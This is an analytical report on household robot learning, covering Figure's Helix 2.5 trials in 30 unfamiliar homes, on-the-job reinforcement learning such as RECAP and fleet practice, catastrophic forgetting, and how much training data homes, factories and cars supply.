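Figure had already filmed its previous model, Helix 02, doing similar chores. *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* shows a robot side-stepping between a coffee table and a couch, and *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two robots tidying a bedroom together in under two minutes. Both were demonstrations, but for Helix 2.5, Figure ran 140 trials of each of three chores and published the number that failed.

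Figure first trained a base model on Index, its collection of videos that people film of themselves doing everyday tasks and upload through an app (*Introducing Index*). It then trained a separate policy from that base for each chore.

"Zero-shot" therefore meant that the homes and objects were new to the robot, but the chores were not. According to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, Figure set aside toys, towels and bedding for the test. An AI model and then a human reviewer checked that none of them appeared in the training data for the chores. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces were those already in the homes. Figure also didn't use test results to choose which version of each policy to run. Choosing that way could easily have inflated the score.

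The base model had probably seen people do similar chores. None of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data, according to 华尔街见闻, but the collection is so large that even a small share could be a lot of video. Index takes in about 35 minutes of video per second, or some 50,000 hours a day, and 1.90% of that would be over 900 hours. That is the most one day's uploads could contribute, because Figure filters the videos and may have trained on only some of them.

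Before each trial, staff scattered toys over the floor and furniture, dropped the towels without arranging them, or messed up the bedding. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 智东西, describes the comparison between policies as blind. Presumably this means the people running the trials didn't know which policy they were testing, and so couldn't scatter the toys in a way that favored one.

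### Reading the 56%

Figure gave no partial credit for its headline result. A folded towel that missed the basket counted as a failure, and so did any trial in which a person had to step in for safety. The time limit was one minute for each toy, pillow, and side of the duvet, and three minutes for each towel.

Figure also ran the same trials with a policy that had the same architecture and the same data on each chore, but started from random parameters instead of being pretrained on Index. The last column below, calculated from the results, gives the success rate per item that would produce each total if a robot's chance with one item didn't depend on the others. The items are 14 toys, four towels, or two pillows and two duvet corners.

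| Chore | What had to be done | Without Index | With Index | Implied success per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13–15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 81% without, 94% with |
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) | 54% without, 89% with |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet corners at the head, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) | 58% without, 91% with |
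| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) | |

(Figure's text gives 9% for the total without Index, but the counts in its chart come to 8.3%.)

Tidying has the lowest success rate of the three chores but the highest rate per item, so it may be the hardest mainly because it involves the most items. A robot that succeeds at 90% of short tasks, as Robot Utility Models did, would complete four in a row only 66% of the time, so Helix 2.5's results on longer chores are not a step back.

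On the other hand, the eightfold rise in tidying success corresponds to a much smaller rise per toy, from 81% to 94%. Strict scoring makes progress look dramatic once a robot is fairly good at each part of the task. The robot now leaves behind about one toy in 16, and it would have to cut that to about one in 130 to clear the whole room 90% of the time.

These rates already include retries. In one filmed run that 智东西 describes, the robot missed the last toy, changed its angle and tried again. When it had trouble with a bed, it could step back or walk round to the other side. This is direct evidence that a robot can recover from some of its own mistakes in an unfamiliar home, which the argument for starting early in homes depends on. A breakdown of the 183 failures would help most, because a toy left under the sofa counts the same as a robot that a person had to stop before it hit a lamp,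 even though the toy is a much less serious failure.

Only the pretraining differed in the comparison with the unpretrained policy, so Index very probably caused the improvement. The result shows that Index is much better than no pretraining. But few makers would start from random parameters, and Figure itself hadn't done so with Helix 02. The usual starting point is a model trained on pictures and text, and the result doesn't show how much better Index is than that.

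Figure's claim about further growth also rests on a different measurement, the error in predicting the robot's next action. Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest amount, and found that this error fell smoothly. It could forecast the largest model's error from the smaller ones to within 0.54% of the total range. The fit is impressive, but the error was measured on recordings. Because mistakes compound over a chore, we can't infer from a smooth fall in that error how fast the number of finished chores will rise.

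### How much did the new homes matter?

The robot succeeded 56% of the time in unfamiliar homes, but the unfamiliarity didn't necessarily cause all the failures. To find out whether it did, Figure would have had to run the same policy in homes where it had trained and compare the success rates. The published results don't include this comparison, but they include a rough substitute.

Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy trained for the same work on data from the place where it would be tested. According to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 matched the older model's success rate using half as much data to learn the work. Figure presents this as a gain in efficiency, but it also means that the older model was no more reliable, even when tested in a place it had training data from.

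Together with the π0.5 result, this suggests that much of the remaining failure comes from the chores themselves. Folding a thick towel is difficult even in a kitchen the robot knows. The evidence is only suggestive, because Helix 02 had different pretraining as well as local data, and an improved base model could have hidden a real drop in performance in new homes. The π0.5 comparison has fewer confounding differences, but it used partial credit and mock rooms. Both results are still evidence against the idea that homes differ so much that a robot must learn each one from scratch.

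Unfamiliar homes may matter more as robots improve. A robot that drops one towel in nine has plenty of ordinary failures to fix first. Once it fails only one time in a thousand, the oddities of a particular home, such as a bed against two walls, could cause most of the remaining failures.

The argument over Figure's results was about this distinction. Tony Zhao, who runs the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics, responded that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, went further and called the numbers proof that imitation learning doesn't generalise. By his definition, a system generalises only if it works in the new place every time.

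Zhao is right, even though he has a competing product to sell. Ensslen's definition is too strict to be useful, because a robot that fails to make a bed as often in its own laboratory as in an unfamiliar home would count as failing to generalise, when its problem is that it makes beds badly. Completing 237 chores among unfamiliar furniture shows some generalisation, though the robot is not yet ready to be sold as a product.

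Sunday Robotics reports a much higher success rate for its ACT-2 model, which folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. 极客公园 warns that the two rates aren't comparable, because a Sunday trial was one garment and a Figure trial was four towels plus a basket. But the difference in counting explains only a little of the gap. If a robot folds each garment successfully 99.1% of the time, it would fold four in a row 96% of the time, compared with Figure's 62%. The rest of the gap could come from the robots, the fabrics, the basket or the test locations, and nobody has run both robots in the same homes.

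Some researchers are instead separating planning from movement. In Stanford's HomeBody, from September 2026, a general language model decides what to do and calls a library of motor skills to do it. Such a system could in principle take on a new chore by combining old skills, without demonstrations of the whole chore. It might also detect that a drawer is stuck and try something else, a kind of reasoning that 极客公园 says many people in the industry now expect after seeing GPT-6. But better planning doesn't make a robot's hand more precise, so if most failures in new homes come from grasping and folding, it will help only where there is another way to do the job.

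### The homes were easy in some respects

Figure chose both the homes it rented and the chores. It left the furniture as it was, which makes the test more realistic than one in a mock flat, but 极客公园's reporter thought the homes in the video looked like 30 well-lit show flats. If Figure avoided homes with steep stairs, dim rooms or very crowded bedrooms, the success rate applies only to homes like the ones it chose. A fairer test would draw addresses at random from volunteers and report every home the robot couldn't enter.

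Objects are a similar problem, because a family's toys include broken ones, tiny ones and ones that don't belong in the basket. 爱范儿 mentions Lego on the carpet and charging cables between sofa cushions as mess that rented homes may lack. The task here was also simpler than tidying usually is, since every scattered toy went to the same place and nobody had to decide what counted as clutter.

Accounts of the trials describe staff but no residents, children or pets. Their absence matters for performance as well as safety. A toddler can take a toy back out of the basket, and a dog can lie down on the duvet. The robot would then have to notice that its work had been undone, or wait for the dog to move, and Figure's scoring didn't cover either ability. A person also stood ready to intervene, so the trials can't show what would happen if the robot got into trouble while alone.

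Three chores are not many, and a robot that folds towels might be unable to wipe a mirror or put away food, two tasks the writer at 爱范儿 would have liked to see. The writer suggests that a robot that did 10 to 12 chores with 80–90% success would be a more attractive candidate for limited trials with families. That success rate seems reasonable for chores where a failure leaves a towel on the floor, but it would be far too low for cooking.

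The trials were also short, with time limits of at most 15 minutes for the toys, 12 for the towels and four for the bed. 智东西 timed one filmed tidying run at about a minute and a half and one set of towels at over five minutes. At that pace, the 87 successful towel trials alone would last more than seven hours. The four hours of footage posted by Figure's founder, Adcock (2026), must therefore be a selection or partly sped up, and the trial counts are better evidence than the video.

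Epoch AI judges robots on reliability, speed, cost and transfer to new places. Figure's experiment is strong on transfer by the standards of the field and reasonably good on reliability over a few minutes. It gives almost no evidence on cost, because the robot still needs staff to set the scene and watch it work, so it hasn't yet saved any labour.

### A first visit and a hundredth

A buyer also can't use the 56% figure to predict how well the robot will work on its hundredth day at home. Bed-making, for example, had a 67% success rate. The robot might succeed on two days out of three in every home, or it might always succeed in 20 of the homes and never in the other 10, perhaps because those beds are too low or too close to a wall. Both patterns produce the same average, so a family can't tell from it whether their robot would make the bed every day, on some days or never.

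Figure's trials could help distinguish these cases, because each home had on average just under five attempts at each chore. The company says the robot succeeded at least once in every home, but this is a weak test. With 14 attempts per home across the three chores, a robot that succeeded only one time in five would have about a 96% chance of at least one success in any given home. Results for each chore in each home would be much more informative.

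The 420 trials took place in 30 homes, so they are also less independent than they look. Several attempts on the same bed test the same frame, mattress height and gap beside the wall, so they provide less evidence about other people's beds than the same number of attempts in separate homes. The number of homes therefore matters more than the number of trials for predicting what will happen in the next home.

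Over a hundred days, the conditions would change too. The family would buy different towels, move the sofa and leave the basket in another room. The robot's joints and fingers would wear. Some changes would help, since the owners would learn which toys the robot can't pick up and where to leave the towels. But a robot with a fixed policy would keep making any mistake that the family's particular bed causes.

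In such a home, a small amount of data from that home could be more useful than better average performance across all homes. Dobb-E needed only 20 minutes to learn a short task, but a person had to provide the demonstrations. A robot that improved through its own practice could need less help from the family. The 56% measures Helix 2.5's performance before it had learned anything from the homes it was in.

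## Experiments in which robots improve through their own practice

Robots get better at a job by practising it, and a few hundred attempts can make a clear difference. In the best-known experiments, robots that fold laundry and make espresso more than doubled the number of jobs they finished per hour. A fleet of robots that pack phones cut its failures from about one in five to one in sixty. But people judged the attempts, reset the scene and often took over when a robot went wrong. Much of that help is already part of a factory's ordinary work, but a household would mostly have to arrange it.

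### How RECAP grades a robot's attempts

In November 2025 Physical Intelligence released π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model that it trained with a method called RECAP. As Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π∗0.6*, describe it, the method combines imitation learning with reinforcement learning:

1. The team pretrains a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot.
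2. It trains the model further on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso, until the robot is good enough to practise.
3. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times. During some attempts an expert watches and takes over by teleoperation when the robot makes a mistake.
4. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
5. A second network, the value function, learns from these marks to predict how close the robot is to finishing.
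6. The team uses the value function to grade the movements in the recordings, then retrains the policy with the grades included.
7. The new policy goes back to the robots, and the cycle repeats from step 3.

The recordings help with compounding errors because they come from situations the policy itself gets into. But marking an attempt as a failure doesn't show which movement was at fault. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a post for general readers, gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, into an espresso machine because it gripped the handle at the wrong angle earlier.

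The value function finds such mistakes by counting time. Each step costs the robot one point, finishing successfully costs nothing extra, and failing costs a large fixed penalty. If the robot is on course to succeed, its value V is therefore minus the number of steps it still needs. The advantage, A, is how much better a movement turned out than expected:

A = R + V(after) − V(before)

V(before) is the prediction before the movement, V(after) is the prediction 50 steps later, and R is the reward in between, normally −50. The controller takes 50 steps a second, so the two predictions are one second apart.

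Suppose the robot reaches for the portafilter when the value function predicts another 4,000 steps. If it gets a good grip, the prediction a second later might be 3,930 steps, so A = −50 − 3,930 + 4,000 = 20. The robot has got 70 steps closer to finishing in only 50 steps. If it grips the handle at a bad angle, the prediction might rise to 4,300 steps, so A = −50 − 4,300 + 4,000 = −350. The grip gets the bad grade, even though the failure it causes comes later. (The real system rescales the values to lie between −1 and 0.)

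During training, the policy's instruction includes the words "Advantage: positive" if A is above a cut-off for that task, and "Advantage: negative" if it isn't. The team usually set the cut-off so that about 40% of the practice data counted as positive (*π∗0.6*, 2025, first version, appendix). Human corrections always count as positive. The policy learns from both good and bad movements, and learns to tell them apart. At run time, its instruction always includes "Advantage: positive", so it acts as it learned to in the better cases. This lets the team use failed attempts without teaching the robot to repeat them.

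### What the practice achieved

The team tested RECAP on two arms mounted in a fixed position, with simple two-fingered grippers. The final policy beat all the earlier models it was compared with, including π0.5 and a version of π0.6 trained without reinforcement learning. The most useful comparison is with the same model after step 2, when it had learned from demonstrations of the task but hadn't yet practised it. The table shows the final results and how much they changed from that version.

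| Task | What counted as success | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item folded and stacked within 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Over 90% success after one round; 50% more items per hour after two |
| Varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | Folded and stacked within 500 seconds | 450 attempts alone, 287 with corrections | More than twice as many per hour, about half the failures; success below 90% |
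| Double espresso | Every step done within 200 seconds, no serious mistake | 414 attempts alone, 429 with corrections | More than twice as many per hour, about half the failures; success above 90% |
| Cardboard boxes in a factory | Assembled, labelled and stacked within 600 seconds | Two rounds, each with 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | About 90% success at folding and labelling; twice as many per hour after round two |

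The robot's own attempts seem to account for much of the improvement. The team used no corrections for the T-shirts and shorts, and a version trained only on demonstrations and corrections did worse on that task. The robot also completed fewer items per hour when trained on the same data with two standard reinforcement learning methods. But the team didn't test a baseline in which staff spent the same amount of time recording more demonstrations, so the experiment can't show whether practice was the most efficient way to improve.

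The box-assembling robots finished fewer boxes per hour after the first round of practice than before it, and improved only after the second. Owners might give up on a household robot that got worse for its first few months of practice, before it had a chance to improve.

The size of the gain on espresso is also uncertain. According to the company's post, the success rate more than doubled. If it reached just over 90%, failures must have fallen at least fivefold, whereas the paper reports that they fell by roughly half. The paper's more modest figure seems safer to use.

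A smaller test suggests that practice can eliminate a specific kind of failure. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this improvement came entirely from the robot's own attempts, but the appendix to the first version lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment.

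The company also filmed long runs. Amin and colleagues report that the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in a new home for over two hours, both without interruption. Physical Intelligence counts 50 items in the laundry run, or roughly one every two and a half minutes, and 59 boxes in a run at a chocolate factory. These runs are good evidence of endurance, but the robot wasn't learning during them.

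The laundry run also didn't test learning in a home, because the robot had practised elsewhere. For the measured results, the team tested each policy in the setting where it had practised. Those results show that practice in a setting improves performance there, but none of them measures improvement from practice in an occupied home.

### What each round needed, and who would supply it

Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on people for success labels, corrections and resets. It also needs many attempts and a lot of computing. A round of retraining took about 200 hours on average on an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, with a range of 20 to 520 hours.

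| What a round needs | In a factory | In a household |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of attempts at one task | Normal production supplies them within days or weeks | Ordinary chores supply them over months or years |
| A success label for each attempt | Quality inspection can supply many of them | The owner or software has to judge |
| Resets | The next flat box arrives anyway | The family undoes most chores, but only at its own pace |
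| Expert corrections | Staff on site or remote operators can learn to give them | The owner has to learn, or a remote operator has to see into the home |
| Retraining away from the robot | The maker does it | The maker does it, if the family lets recordings leave the home |

Laundry is a much better candidate than the dishwasher for learning in a single home, because it gives a robot more chances to practice. One round of practice with the factory boxes took 960 attempts, which three robots working at the same time would finish in about 53 hours if each attempt lasted the full ten minutes. A household that runs its dishwasher once a day would need 2.6 years to supply that many attempts. A round of laundry practice takes 300 attempts, and a family that washes 40 garments a week would supply them in less than two months.

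Labels of success and failure are hard to get. Factories already check their products, but even the factory experiment used human annotators. A family could press a button after each chore, but would probably stop bothering after a few weeks. Software could judge the attempts instead, but its mistakes would matter more as the robot improved. Suppose it misjudges 10% of successes and 10% of failures. If the robot fails 10% of the time, half of the attempts marked as failures are really successes. If the robot fails only 1% of the time, about 92% are.

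Corrections from owners could also be less useful than those from experts. RECAP treats every correction as positive, so a clumsy one teaches the robot the same clumsy movement. Amin and colleagues note that even trained operators can't guarantee the best behaviour and that taking over disrupts the robot's work. The quality of corrections matters because a person was available to correct their espresso robot in 429 of its 843 practice attempts. This makes it less likely that owners will be able to teach a robot casually as they live with it, although they may find it easier to give good spoken hints than to steer two arms well.

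Retraining is not much of an obstacle if many homes share one policy. If each home has its own, one round of practice at one chore would take about 200 chip-hours per home at the experiment's average, or 200,000 for 1,000 homes. That is a reason not to retrain a large model separately for every home, but a smaller update for each home could take far less computing.

### What Weave's laundry data added

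Data from a working robot can also help without reinforcement learning. Weave builds laundry-folding robots for homes and already has earlier versions in businesses around San Francisco. In a post published by Physical Intelligence (2026), Weave compared two versions of π0.6, the model on which π∗0.6 is based. The developers fine-tuned both versions but included Weave's data in the pretraining of only one.

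With the extra data, each full load of laundry involved 42% fewer missed grasps and 50% fewer interventions by Weave's remote specialists. Two or more misses in a row counted as one missed grasp, and single misses didn't count.

The result supports fleet learning by suggesting that recordings from one company's robots can make a shared model more useful to that company. It is weaker evidence about homes. The videos come from a laundromat, and Weave didn't state where it made the measurements or how many loads it measured. The scale on its chart runs to 20 interventions per load, so the robots may still have needed several per load after the number was halved. Weave also didn't separate recordings of robots working alone from recordings of people steering them, so the gain could have come mostly from human demonstrations.

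Another company in the same post, Ultra, uses π0.6 to pack orders in warehouses. Its remote staff step in when the model fails, and the recordings help train the next version. Ultra collects these corrections during work that customers already pay for. Weave can do the same in laundromats, where it may be cheaper for a home robot to practise folding than in a family's living room.

### Quicker practice and larger fleets

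RECAP retrains a large model between rounds, so the robot doesn't improve while it works. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a faster method, called RL tokens. The large model stays fixed and passes a compressed summary of what it has computed to a small network, which adjusts the movements the large model proposes. The small network trains on the robot itself, with hundreds of updates a second, so the robot can change how it does a narrow part of a task after each attempt.

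The company tested the method on tightening a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a power cord. For the Ethernet cable, the median attempt took 66 time steps after practice, compared with 228 before it and 146 when a person steered the robot. The robot needed only 15 minutes of practice data, but the whole session took two hours because of resets and other overhead. In a home, someone would have to spend time unplugging the cable between attempts, unless the robot could learn to do it.

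Using more robots also speeds up practice. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, had 16 two-armed robots practise eight tasks at once for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours. The tasks included restocking shelves, brewing tea and packing shoes. The robots shared one policy, which a central computer kept updating from their attempts and from human interventions.

| Training | Average score, all eight tasks | Average score, four long tasks |
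|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| RECAP, as adapted by Wang and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| The new method, before live practice | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| The new method, after four hours of live practice | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Making better use of old recordings, including failures, raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.88, and four hours of live practice then raised it to 0.95. The long tasks gained most, as the theory of compounding error would predict, but their scores include partial credit, such as half a point for a step that needed one retry.

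The 96-robot experiment in *Learning from Fleet Experience* went furthest in reducing expert help. Experts provided demonstrations and corrections only to prepare the first policy. In the phone-packing task, success then rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, or from 25 failures in 120 trials to 2. The trials used two robots that had collected none of the training data, so the skill carried over to other robots. Across the experiment's five tasks, final success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%.

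More robots generally produced better policies when each robot practised for the same amount of time, but people also had to do more labelling and resetting as the fleet grew. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or about once per robot every 35 hours. Software restarted failed robot processes while the other robots carried on, and faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time. At the same rate, a household robot working two hours a day would have a fault about every two and a half weeks, and a family with only one robot would have no others to carry on working.

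These fleets provide better evidence about learning in factories than in homes. Dozens of robots packing the same phones pool closely related experience, whereas robots in different homes handle different racks, beds and towels. Pooling experience from many homes may still help, because a policy can learn from it what varies between them, but these experiments didn't test that.

Practice in the customer's home may turn out to be unnecessary. *FIERCE* (2026), a paper on training fast specialist policies, notes that the general model π0.7 reportedly matches specialised reinforcement learning policies on some tasks. If general models keep catching up, makers could do most of the practice in laundries, mock kitchens and their own buildings, then deliver robots with a fixed policy.

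### Adapting to a single home

A robot that adapts to one home should need much less data than a robot learning a chore from scratch. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) examines cases in which a pretrained policy is almost reliable enough to use in a new setting. It finds that most available vision-language-action models don't consistently improve from one or two demonstrations alone, but concludes that one demonstration followed by practice is workable in many settings.

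This approach would suit a family well because an owner could show the robot once how to open a drawer that sticks, then let it learn the rest through practice. But neither this study nor the Dobb-E experiments show how much a robot would improve after working in one family's home.

The owner's ability to teach may matter as much as the robot's ability to learn. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), people who care for older adults, including nurses, relatives and neighbours, teach a pair of robot arms over three visits to Georgia Tech's Aware Home, choosing the tasks themselves on the third. The study examines how well people predict the robot's performance, because an owner who overestimates the robot will stop teaching too early. The study is closer to household use than most robotics experiments, but three visits to a research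 home are very different from months of chores in one's own home.

### Learning a new chore can erase an old one

A robot that learns on the job can also lose skills, because training on a new task changes parameters that an old task depends on. Researchers call severe losses of this kind catastrophic forgetting. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured it on real robot arms. They trained the model π0.5 on five tasks in turn, such as stacking and hanging objects, then tested it on all five. They repeated this with five tasks that needed two arms. Scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit.

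| Training | One-arm tasks | Two-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| One policy, tasks in turn, new data only | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One policy, tasks in turn, with some old data mixed in | 97.2 | 97.2 |

Without the old data, the one-arm policy's score fell to 20 on its first task and to zero on its second. Mixing old recordings into the training data, a method called experience replay, solved the problem. Storing 2% of the recordings was enough to prevent a loss on earlier tasks, on average. But training also had to use them often enough. When only 5% of training batches came from the stored recordings, the policy lost about 21 points on earlier tasks.

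Tests in simulation gave similar results. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), the model π0 lost about 70 percentage points on earlier tasks in one set when it trained only on new data, but almost nothing when it also trained on some old data, a method called replay. The title's "surprisingly resistant" therefore applies to models trained with replay. Some of the lost skill was still in the network, since a little retraining quickly restored it.

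Robots that learn by reinforcement rather than imitation may not need data from earlier tasks to remember them. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) trained models on three sets of simulated tasks, one task after another, with no access to earlier data. Average success on earlier tasks fell by one percentage point at most, and in one set it rose. This depended on using a large pretrained model, training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and learning from the current policy's own attempts. Removing any one of these made forgetting much worse.

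Zhu and colleagues give good reasons to be cautious about simulated results, since the tasks in the usual benchmarks resemble each other and some may already have been in the models' pretraining data. Still, the evidence suggests that engineers can manage forgetting, so it is a poor reason to think that home robots can't learn on the job. Forgetting does make learning in one home more work, because someone has to store recordings of old chores and check that the robot can still do them. For example, a robot that spends the summer practising on T-shirts should be tested on jumpers before winter.

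RECAP mostly avoids the problem by restarting each round from the original pretrained model, partly to prevent drift, and by training a separate policy for each task. A single-task policy is enough for a café robot that makes coffee all day, but a household robot with 30 chores would need 30 policies or one policy that learns them all.

### Months of learning without supervision

None of these experiments had a robot learn for months in an occupied home without supervision. Wang and colleagues' robots updated their shared policy for four hours and the Ethernet robot learned for two, with people on hand both times. Such short experiments can't show whether a robot that improves quickly in an afternoon would keep improving for a year, level off after a week, or slowly get worse.

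A robot could get worse with practice if its attempts are graded wrongly. RECAP's reward favours finishing quickly. Suppose a camera checks only that no clothes are left on the bed. Stuffing a shirt into a drawer is faster than folding it, so it would get a better grade, and every round of training would make stuffing more likely. A person marking the attempts in a laboratory would notice, but an owner at home might not open the drawer until the habit was well established. By then, the robot's training data might include hundreds of creased shirts marked as successes.

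What the family did would also affect what the robot learned. A child might take toys back out of the basket before the camera checked it, so that a success was recorded as a failure. If the owners tidied up after the robot, its failures could be recorded as successes. And if they stopped asking for chores it did badly, it would get little practice at the tasks it most needed to improve.

A useful test would place robots in a few dozen homes for at least six months. Each robot could alternate weekly between its original policy and its updated one, so that both were tested in the same home with the same family. People who didn't know which policy was running could judge a sample of the chores. The researchers would also need to record how long the family spent helping, and to retest chores the robot hadn't done for months. The test would need safety limits on what the updates could change,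 since each new version might need checking before it ran near children.

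## How much training data each setting supplies, and on what terms

A robot that practises in one home gathers few recordings, so its maker needs data from elsewhere. Carmakers rarely have this problem, because they can collect data from the millions of cars people already drive every day. People don't routinely record their chores, so several makers of household robots now pay them to do so. Figure alone takes in about 50,000 hours of this video a day, far more than a thousand household robots could record, but the video lacks some of the information a robot needs.

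### What ordinary work leaves behind

A car with cameras can record the road along with how its driver steers, accelerates and brakes. Imitation learning can use all of this data, and collecting it costs almost nothing because the driver was making the trip anyway. Most of the driving also happens in public space. Agility Robotics describes self-driving companies as collecting data every day with massive fleets, some with a person at the wheel. Driverless cars add more data. Waymo's have driven over 200 million miles, which would be about 10 million hours at an average of 20 miles an hour.

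Factories and warehouses also produce many hours of data, but the data contains few surprises. Ken Goldberg, a UC Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of Ambi Robotics, reports in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that the company's parcel-sorting machines gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages. That is about 520 packages per hour of robot time, and software can check most of the results, since a package either reaches its bin or doesn't. Most industrial robots do far more repetitive work, such as welding. Goldberg says companies save little of the data from this work, partly because it varies so little.

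Permission is also simpler to get at work, because one company usually owns the building and employs the people in it. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅, describes a clothing factory that gave its sewing workers head-mounted cameras and paid them an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour to wear them. Soon nearly everyone wore one, and many didn't mind where the video went. Employment terms make the data easy to collect, but they don't guarantee that workers know what they have agreed to.

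People do chores with their own hands and leave no record, and nobody routinely operates robot arms to wash dishes, so a household robot has no equivalent of a human driver to copy. Few household robots are in use, and their recordings include family members and visitors as well as the buyer. Homes do offer variety. The blog post *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* calls the home the most obvious source of steady novelty, but adds that having remote operators step in on demand is an "excruciating" way to collect it. According to *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025), Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, thinks the shortage of training data is easier to solve in homes than in warehouses or factories. That is probably true for each hour of data collected, but hours of home data are hard to get.

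### A million cars and a thousand home robots

Suppose one company can record data from a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, and another from a thousand household robots, each working two hours a day.

- Cars: 1,000,000 × 1 = 1,000,000 hours a day
- Robots: 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 hours a day

The cars supply 500 times as much data as the robots. The difference is larger for demonstrations, because a person steers the car the whole time. If operators steer the robots for a tenth of their working hours, the robots yield 200 hours of demonstrations a day, and the ratio becomes 5,000 to 1. An event that happens once in 100,000 hours would appear in the cars' data ten times a day and in the robots' data once every 50 days.

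The carmaker wouldn't keep all of this, because most driving is uneventful. If it kept the most useful 1%, it would add 10,000 hours a day, only five times the robots' total. Even 2,000 hours a day is a lot for robotics. At that rate, the robots would record half a million hours in 250 days, as much as Generalist AI, a company that trains models for robots, had collected by April 2026. A thousand household robots would therefore be a valuable source of data if their owners let the maker use all of it.

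### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg's editorial made the best-known estimate of how far robots are behind language models in training data. He calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Fifteen trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models train on, are about 11 trillion words, which would take about 90,000 years to read at 230 words a minute without stopping.

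Robots need training video paired with the commands that moved the robot. The largest such dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of data, and many people and robots working in parallel had taken a little under a year to collect it. At that rate, a dataset as large as a language model's would take 100,000 years to collect. Goldberg estimates that all of YouTube comes to only about 35,000 years of video, none of it paired with robot commands.

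Makers are now collecting data faster than the 2025 rate that the estimate assumes. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reported 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, with over 10,000 hours added each week. The Chinese retailer JD plans to collect 10 million hours of human video in two years with up to 600,000 people, according to 易. The table shows how long it would take to collect 100,000 years of data (about 877 million hours) at various rates.

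| Source | Hours a day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset in Goldberg's estimate | 24 | 100,000 years |
| Generalist AI, late 2025 | 1,400 | 1,700 years |
| A thousand home robots, two hours each | 2,000 | 1,200 years |
| JD's plan | 13,700 | 175 years |
| Uploads to Figure's Index | 50,000 | 48 years |
| A million cars, one hour each | 1,000,000 | 2.4 years |

These are different kinds of data. JD's and Figure's recordings show people, not robots, and Generalist AI uses hand-held devices as well as robots. Goldberg could fairly reply that the gap in data collected by robots has closed much less than the table suggests.

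The blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* responds to Goldberg with its own estimate. It sets a target of 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2. It assumes that a robot records ten frames a second and counts each frame as one token, so one robot would need about 6,300 years. The post multiplies this by ten, because no robot gathers useful data around the clock, and rounds up to 70,000 years. It then divides by 1,000 for a fleet of 1,000 robots, by ten for simulation and by ten again for human video, which gives 0.7 years.

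The last two steps overestimate the data. If each year of robot data comes with ten years of simulation and ten years of video, the total is 21 years of data, not 100, and the fleet needs 3.3 years. The post's broader conclusion, that a billion-dollar project could do this within a few years, still holds, but it assumes that simulation and video can replace robot data. The post notes that they may not be able to if the hard part of robotics turns out to be contact between gripper and object.

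Generalist AI went further and declared that robotics is "No Longer Limited By Data". Its own results fit that slogan rather badly. The company found that a model's error in predicting the next movement, after further training on a particular job, follows a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here D is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each job. Under this law, more data always reduces the error, but each additional sequence reduces it by less. If α were 0.1, doubling the data would cut the error by 7%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. Generalist AI also found that quality and diversity mattered more than volume, so the number of hours in a dataset is a poor guide to how useful it is.

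Goldberg also assumes that robots need as much data as language models. That might be true of a robot that can do anything, but Ambi's machines work commercially with 22 years of data on parcels. Goldberg recommends combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as geometric motion planning, to make robots reliable enough for paid work. That work then produces data that improves the robot and helps it learn related tasks, a cycle he calls a data flywheel.

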